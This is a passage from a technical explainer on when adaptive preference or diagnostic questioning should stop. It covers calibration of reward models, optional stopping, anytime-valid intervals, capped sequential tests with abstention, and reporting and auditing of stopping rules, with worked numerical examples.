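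The study also reports how often a model is confident and wrong, as a share of all comparisons. A designer of a stopping rule needs the share of confident predictions that are wrong, which can be much higher. Suppose a model is confident about 400 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 40 of those wrong. The first measure is 4%, but a system that stops asking about a pair once the model is confident will be wrong on 10% of the pairs it skips. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. If annotators pick the better response only 90% of the time, even a perfect model will disagree with 10% of their answers. Asking several people about the disputed pairs helps distinguish model errors from labeling mistakes.

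Calibration may not carry over from one use to another. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. Without correction, the reward models consistently overestimated this chance, especially when a weaker language model was writing the solution. A similar risk for preference queries is a wrong assumption about noise, which also made Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's loss bound unreliable.

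### When the language model changes

Training a language model against a reward model changes the responses the reward model has to score. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the original language model's answers are between 100 and 200 words long. A reward model that can represent only "longer is better" or "shorter is better" will learn the first rule, and more comparisons of these answers will make it more confident. Training then pushes the language model toward 600-word answers, which people dislike.

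Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons of the original responses may not make a reward model accurate on new ones. If the model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the original responses generally differs from the best fit to the new ones. A stopping rule that uses only the original responses can therefore correctly indicate that the estimate has settled, even though the estimate is wrong for the new responses.

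A sign of a misleading confidence signal is a reward that keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses stays the same or gets worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, because training pushes the model toward responses that were rare or absent in the original data. The designer should therefore ask people to compare a random sample of the current model's responses, and resume collecting preferences if the reward model's calibration has deteriorated.

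Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new labels. It weights each old comparison by how much more likely the current model is than the original model to write the two responses. If the current model is twice as likely to write one and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. The correction works less well when the models differ greatly, because a few comparisons then dominate. The guaranteed error limit grows in proportion to the largest weight.

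Calibration sometimes holds throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a reward through 100 training steps and checked all 25,600 responses in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, a small and steady underestimate. Every response could be checked because the tasks had an answer key. A designer working with human preferences, which have no answer key, has to keep collecting judgements to get the same evidence.

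### Checking after every answer

Optional stopping means stopping as soon as the results look convincing. A Bayesian posterior remains correct under optional stopping if its model of the person is right. The probability of a whole session is the probability of the answers multiplied by the probability of continuing after each earlier answer and stopping after the last. The stopping rule depends only on the answers, so this second probability is the same whether the person prefers A or B. It therefore cancels when the system compares the two hypotheses, leaving the same posterior as if the number of questions had been fixed.

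In the two-option example, stopping at a lead of 8 gives the 3.8% error that the system reports if each answer is right 60% of the time, as the system assumes. If the true figure is 55%, the system still reports 3.8% but is wrong 17% of the time.

Optional stopping makes the mistaken assumption much more harmful when the person has no preference. After a fixed 65 answers, the system would wrongly report at least 95% confidence in a preference in about 32% of sessions. If it instead keeps asking until one option leads by 8 answers, it would do so in every session, because chance eventually produces that lead.

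Confidence can also mislead when the starting odds are wrong. Suppose 90% of users prefer A, but the system starts each session with even odds. Its overall error rate is still 3.8%, but when it recommends B, it reports 96% confidence and is right only 74% of the time. Testing calibration separately for each recommendation would reveal this gap.

Hamilton and Tawn show that the choice of pairs, like the choice of when to stop, cancels out of the calculation, so the same answers give the same estimates whether or not the pairing is adaptive. But adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of answers more likely, and an estimate without a suitable penalty is not protected against them. A penalty works like a prior, which expresses, before any answers arrive, how widely the scores are expected to vary.

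Confidence-based stopping has been compared to an experiment that ends after a set number of successes. In the two-option example, suppose the system stops at the first answer for the preferred option and uses the observed share as its estimate. The estimate is 100% if that answer comes first and 50% if it comes second. Over many sessions, the estimates average 77%, although the true figure is 60%. The observed share would be an unbiased estimate if the number of answers were fixed.

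### Intervals that remain valid at every check

Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the results do not determine when questioning stops. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned check, but each further check adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose a system repeatedly asks a person who has no preference between A and B to choose one, and stops when the interval for the share of A answers excludes 50%. If it checks after each large, equal-sized batch of answers, up to ten times, it wrongly finds a preference about 19% of the time. With up to 100 checks, this rises to about 37%, and with no limit it is certain to happen eventually.

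Anytime-valid intervals solve this problem by being wider. A 95% anytime-valid procedure has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value, even if the system checks after every answer and never stops. One way to build such intervals is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claimed share q at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if q is the true share, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The interval therefore excludes q once the gambler has 20 times the original stake.

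If the gambler initially treats every possible share as equally likely, the stake after n answers, a of them for A, has grown by a factor of

[1 / (n + 1)] / (probability of exactly a answers for A if the true share is q)

After 100 answers, an ordinary 95% interval excludes a share of 50% if 60 of the answers favour the same option. The anytime-valid interval requires 66.

The extra protection requires more answers from the person. If the person names their preferred option 60% of the time and the observed share matches this, an ordinary interval at a single planned check needs about 92 answers to exclude 50%, while the anytime-valid interval needs about 280. The more conservative test that Wang and Ding use in their tournament needs 860. Stopping when one option leads by 8 takes only 37 answers on average, but this rule has the correct error rate only if the reliability of the answers is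 known.

An anytime-valid interval needs no prior or known level of reliability, but it assumes that the chance of choosing A stays the same, so it gives no protection if the person becomes tired or changes their mind. For someone with no preference, it will correctly find none in at least 95% of sessions, so those sessions continue until a cap or a tolerance for near-ties ends them.

The guarantee for one pair holds even if the system uses earlier answers to decide when to ask about that pair again. A system that monitors several pairs has to divide the permitted error among them. With 21 pairs and an overall limit of 5%, each pair is allowed an error of about 0.24%, so the imaginary gambler must multiply the stake by 420 instead of 20. For the person who chooses their preferred option 60% of the time, this raises the number of answers needed for one pair from about 280 to 440.

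## Combining a minimum, an early stop and a maximum

A combined rule ends a session early if the answers are clear, and otherwise at a set limit. Fauß and Poor (2020), in *Fading Boundaries*, describe capped sequential tests as the usual choice in practice and trace the idea back to Wald.

### The procedure in order

The designer chooses five settings before the first question.

1. A minimum number of queries. The system doesn't check whether to stop until it has asked this many. Early on, the posterior mostly reflects the starting assumptions, so the signal can cross a threshold by accident.
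2. A signal tied to the decision, such as the chance that the chosen option is more than 5% worse than the best. This keeps the system from asking about things that can't affect the choice, or from spending the whole session on a near-tie.
3. A condition that the signal must meet, such as "at most 10%". If the signal is well calibrated, this limits the risk of a bad choice in sessions that stop early.
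4. A cap. This protects the person's time when the condition is out of reach, because they are close to indifferent or because their answers are noisier than the system assumes.
5. An action for sessions that reach the cap without meeting the condition. The system can choose the leading option anyway, defer the choice or ask someone else. Without a stated action, a guess at the cap looks the same to the user as a confident recommendation.

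*Corrected confidence intervals for secondary parameters following sequential tests* puts the first four settings into one formula. With a minimum of m₀ answers, a required lead of a and a cap of m, the number of questions is

N = the smaller of m and the first n ≥ m₀ at which the lead is at least a

In the two-option example, the required lead of 8 already acts as a minimum of eight answers. Raising the minimum to 12 would affect only the 5% of sessions that reach the lead in eight or ten answers. A minimum matters more when the signal can jump after one or two answers.

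### A cap of 65 in the two-option example

Suppose the system stops at a lead of 8 or after 65 answers, whichever comes first, and at the cap it picks the option in front. The designer can calculate the error by working backwards from the cap, a method that *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) sets out for capped tests in general. Let e(n, m) be the chance of a wrong final choice when the preferred option leads by m after n answers. It is 0 at a lead of 8 and 1 at a lead of −8. After 65 answers, it is 0 if m is positive and 1 if m is negative. Everywhere else,

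e(n, m) = 0.6 × e(n + 1, m + 1) + 0.4 × e(n + 1, m − 1)

The value at e(0, 0) is 6.1%. The same method gives an average of 33.9 answers and the following breakdown.

| How the session ends | Share of sessions | Wrong choices in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 8 | 87.7% | 3.8% |
| Cap, with a lead of 7 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Cap, with a lead of 5 | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Cap, with a lead of 3 | 3.7% | 22.9% |
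| Cap, with a lead of 1 | 3.8% | 40.0% |

About 12% of sessions reach the cap, and 23% of those end with the wrong option. The cap therefore raises the error from 3.8% to 6.1% while saving only three answers on average. Its main benefit is that nobody answers more than 65 questions.

Fauß and Poor note that a designer can keep the original threshold almost unchanged unless the cap is very tight. Here the cap is less than twice the average length of an uncapped session, which is tight enough to affect the choice of threshold.

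The cap shortens sessions more for people with weak preferences. If each answer is right 55% of the time, 28% of sessions reach the cap, and the average session falls from 53 answers to 42. For someone with no preference, the average falls from 64 to 45. But 64% of that person's sessions still end at a lead of 8, where the system assigns high confidence to a preference that doesn't exist. The cap doesn't correct a wrong assumption about noise.

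### Getting back to a 5% error

No rule that always makes a choice can bring the error down to 5% with a cap of 65 answers. Using all 65 gives an error of 5.1%, and stopping early only reduces the evidence. The designer has to raise the cap or let the system decline to choose.

| Rule | Average answers | Maximum | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 65 | 65 | 65 | 5.1% |
| Lead of 8, cap of 65 | 34 | 65 | 6.1% |
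| Lead of 8, cap of 81 | 35 | 81 | 5.0% |
| Lead of 10, cap of 69 | 42 | 69 | 4.9% |
| Lead of 8, cap of 65, no choice at a final lead of 1 | 34 | 65 | 4.8% of choices made |

At 40 seconds per answer, raising the cap to 81 answers adds about one minute to the average session, but the longest sessions grow from 43 minutes to 54. Requiring a lead of 10 keeps the maximum close to 65 answers and adds more than five minutes to the average session. The last rule needs no extra answers and leaves 3.8% of cases undecided.

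The required lead can also shrink as the session goes on, as Fauß and Poor describe. For example, with a lead of 6 after 60 answers, the majority is already settled, so the system can stop.

Whether the system should choose at the cap depends on how long the alternatives take compared with undoing a mistake. If an expert takes 10 minutes and a mistake takes 50 minutes to undo, the acceptable risk is 20%, as before, so the system should ask the expert at a final lead of 1 or 3 and choose for itself at 5 or 7. If undoing a mistake takes only 20 minutes, it should always choose for itself. An expert can help when someone else could know the answer, such as which essay is better. If the question concerns the person's own taste, the system can keep a default or ask again another day.

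Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, work out how much a system saves by leaving some cases undecided. The designer sets a limit δ on wrong recommendations and a separate limit α on undecided cases, both averaged over the cases the system expects to meet. When both limits are small, and leaving out a constant that depends on how common near-ties are, the average number of queries is proportional to

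(1 + ln((α + δ)/δ)) / (α + δ)

With δ at 1%, the formula gives 100 if the system must always choose and 33 if it can leave 9% of cases undecided. The formula is exact only up to a constant factor, so the saving of two thirds is rough. The saving is large because a few near-ties use up most of the queries, and the system should leave those cases undecided.

Their method, Screen-and-Confirm, has most of the parts of the combined procedure. It first queries all options equally, in batches that grow roughly fourfold, until one option is far enough ahead. If the case looks too hard, it stops there. Otherwise it collects a fresh batch and checks the leader using only the new results, since the leader may be ahead partly by luck. The total number of queries is capped. When a case fails, the method usually leaves it undecided, but occasionally, at random, it recommends the leader anyway, which uses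 up the rest of the permitted error. The guarantee covers options with normally distributed scores, so a designer would have to adapt it for comparisons.

### Two systems that combine rules

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) combines a probability threshold with a cap on the number of questions. The system plans a language model's questions in two games, identifying one of 111 hidden items in up to 20 questions and finding the murderer among five suspects in up to ten. It stops when one hypothesis has a probability above 0.8 or the questions run out. Another language model answers the questions, which are about facts rather than preferences, but the stopping problem is the same.

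To allow for ambiguous answers, the system never rules a hypothesis out completely. When an answer contradicts a hypothesis, the system multiplies that hypothesis's weight by 0.3 instead of 0. With five equally likely suspects, three answers that each contradict all four wrong suspects raise the probability of the right one to 90%, but no number of answers can raise it to 100%. Arnould and colleagues tested how this affects the threshold, using an earlier question-planning method with the same softened updates.

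| Game | Threshold | Average questions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | 1.0 | 19.8 | 89.2% |
| Hidden item | 0.8 | 12.8 | 90.1% |
| Murderer | 1.0 | 10.0 | 41.0% |
| Murderer | 0.8 | 5.3 | 33.0% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the rule was effectively a fixed budget. Lowering it to 0.8 saved seven questions in the first game with no visible drop in success. In the second game, it nearly halved the number of questions, and success fell by eight percentage points, although the confidence intervals overlap. CA-BED itself, which uses the 0.8 threshold but plans questions differently, found the murderer in 46% of cases after an average of 7.9 questions. A threshold that works with one method of choosing questions may therefore stop another too early.

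*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum number of questions and the option to give no diagnosis. Its diagnostic assistant uses a language model to phrase questions and interpret the answers, while a separate statistical module tracks the probability of each disease. The assistant asks at least 12 questions, then stops once the probability of one disease reaches the threshold. If none has reached it when the questions run out, the assistant gives no diagnosis.

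Kesmen and colleagues say the minimum makes the starting probabilities unimportant. On 50 simulated patients, accuracy was 70% whether the system started with real disease frequencies or treated all 49 diseases as equally likely. But with equal probabilities, it correctly diagnosed two more of the 13 patients with rare diseases and two fewer of the 17 with moderately common ones. These numbers are too small to show whether 12 questions are enough, and the test varied the starting probabilities rather than the minimum.

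The researchers also varied the threshold. With one language model, the system was right about 78% of patients when it diagnosed everyone. At a threshold of 0.95, it diagnosed 64% of them and was right about 88% of those, or 28 out of 32. That is below the 95% confidence the threshold required, though the sample is small. The sessions ran to completion, and the researchers applied each threshold to the final probabilities, so the results show how withholding uncertain diagnoses affects accuracy, but not how many questions an early stop would save.

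The same study shows how unreliable a forced choice at the cap can be. MediQ, an older diagnostic system, rates its confidence from 1 to 5 and gives a diagnosis at 4 or above. Kesmen and colleagues scored its runs twice, once with a forced diagnosis at the cap and once without one. The difference between the two scores gives the accuracy of the forced diagnoses.

| Test, with 100 simulated patients each | Reached the cap | Right when confident | Right when forced at the cap |
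|---|---|---|---|
| DDxPlus cases, first patient simulator | 37% | 51% | 30% |
| DDxPlus cases, second patient simulator | 56% | 57% | 16% |
| Medical exam cases | 56% | 84% | 34% |

On the exam cases, the forced choices reduce overall accuracy to 56%. A user who saw only that figure would trust the confident diagnoses too little and the forced ones too much.

### Building a confidence guarantee from budgeted runs

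A designer who doesn't know how large a budget to set can start with a small one and increase it. Saad and colleagues do this in FC-CWI, their method for finding an option that beats every other one in noisy comparisons.

1. The system runs an elimination contest with a trial budget T, dropping the lowest-scoring eighth of the options in each round until one is left.
2. It looks for a certificate, which is strong evidence either that the remaining option beats all the others or that the options near the cut-off in every round were clearly losing.
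3. If it finds a certificate, it stops and returns the option. If not, it doubles T and runs a new contest.

A failed run uses up comparisons but doesn't produce a recommendation, so a budget that is too small can't cause a wrong answer by itself. However, each new run could produce a false certificate by chance. The elimination test therefore becomes stricter with each run, dividing the permitted error by n(n + 1) in run n. The first run is allowed half of the permitted error, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and these shares never add up to more than the whole.

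Doubling the budget after each failed run limits how many comparisons a wrong guess can waste. Suppose the runs use 100, 200, 400 and 800 comparisons, and 500 would have been enough. The first three runs fail and the fourth succeeds, using 1,500 comparisons in total, three times as many as necessary. In the worst case, the total is just under four times the number needed. In practice, FC-CWI needs a large pool of annotators, because with 64 options it rejects any trial budget below about 16,000 comparisons. It also has no cap, so the designer has to limit the number of doublings and decide what to do if that limit is reached.

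The opposite construction turns a confidence-based method into a fixed-budget one. Balagopalan and colleagues divide the budget into equal runs, starting with the strictest error target and loosening it each time. With 1,000 queries and four runs, the targets could be 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2, with 250 queries for each. The system cuts off any run that uses up its queries before reaching its own stopping point, and returns the answer from the first run that reaches it. The answer therefore meets a stricter target on easy problems than on hard ones, even though the system doesn't know the difficulty beforehand.

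### What to report

An average of 34 questions could mean that everyone answered about 34, or that most people answered 20 and some answered 65. The designer should therefore report how many sessions ended under each stopping condition, the error rate for each of those groups, and the median and upper percentiles of the question counts. In the two-option example, 88% of sessions reach the required lead, after an average of 30 answers, and have an error rate of 3.8%. The other 12% reach the cap and have an error rate of 23%. The overall error rate of 6.1% doesn't show this difference. The median number of questions is 30 and the 95th percentile is 65.

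The number of questions asked also helps check the model of the person. Fauß and Poor point out that a sequential test always stops close to its threshold, so its final value doesn't show whether the model is wrong. The length of the session is the only clue, and it is weak for a single person but stronger across many people. If answers are right 60% of the time, about 25 of 200 sessions should reach the cap, give or take nine. If 56 do, the answers are probably right closer to 55% of the time, and the error rate among the early stops is 17% instead of 3.8%.

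### Asking some people past the stopping point

The designer can also test a threshold in use, with the same kind of extra questions as in a pilot. The designer picks a small random sample of people before their sessions begin and keeps asking them questions after the rule would have stopped.

Suppose 1,000 people use the system and 50 of them each answer 20 extra questions. This adds an average of one question per person, compared with the 31 saved relative to a fixed budget of 65. Suppose also that all 50 stopped at a lead of 8. If the system's assumptions are right, about 592 of the 1,000 extra answers should favour the option it chose. If answers are right only 55% of the time, about 533 should. Chance typically moves the total by about 16, so the audit can distinguish these two cases.

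The designer should count the extra answers separately from the earlier ones. Combining them would hide most mistakes, because at least 15 of the 20 extra answers would have to favour the other option to overturn a lead of 8. The designer should also count sessions that reached the cap separately and sample them more heavily, because if 12% of sessions reach the cap, a 5% sample would include only about six of them.

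Tiredness can make a sound rule look bad, because the extra questions come at the end of the session. Asking some of them on another day helps to separate fatigue from a wrong choice. The longer sessions also let the designer test stricter thresholds. From ordinary records, the designer can work out what would have happened if the system had stopped sooner, but not what further questions would have changed.
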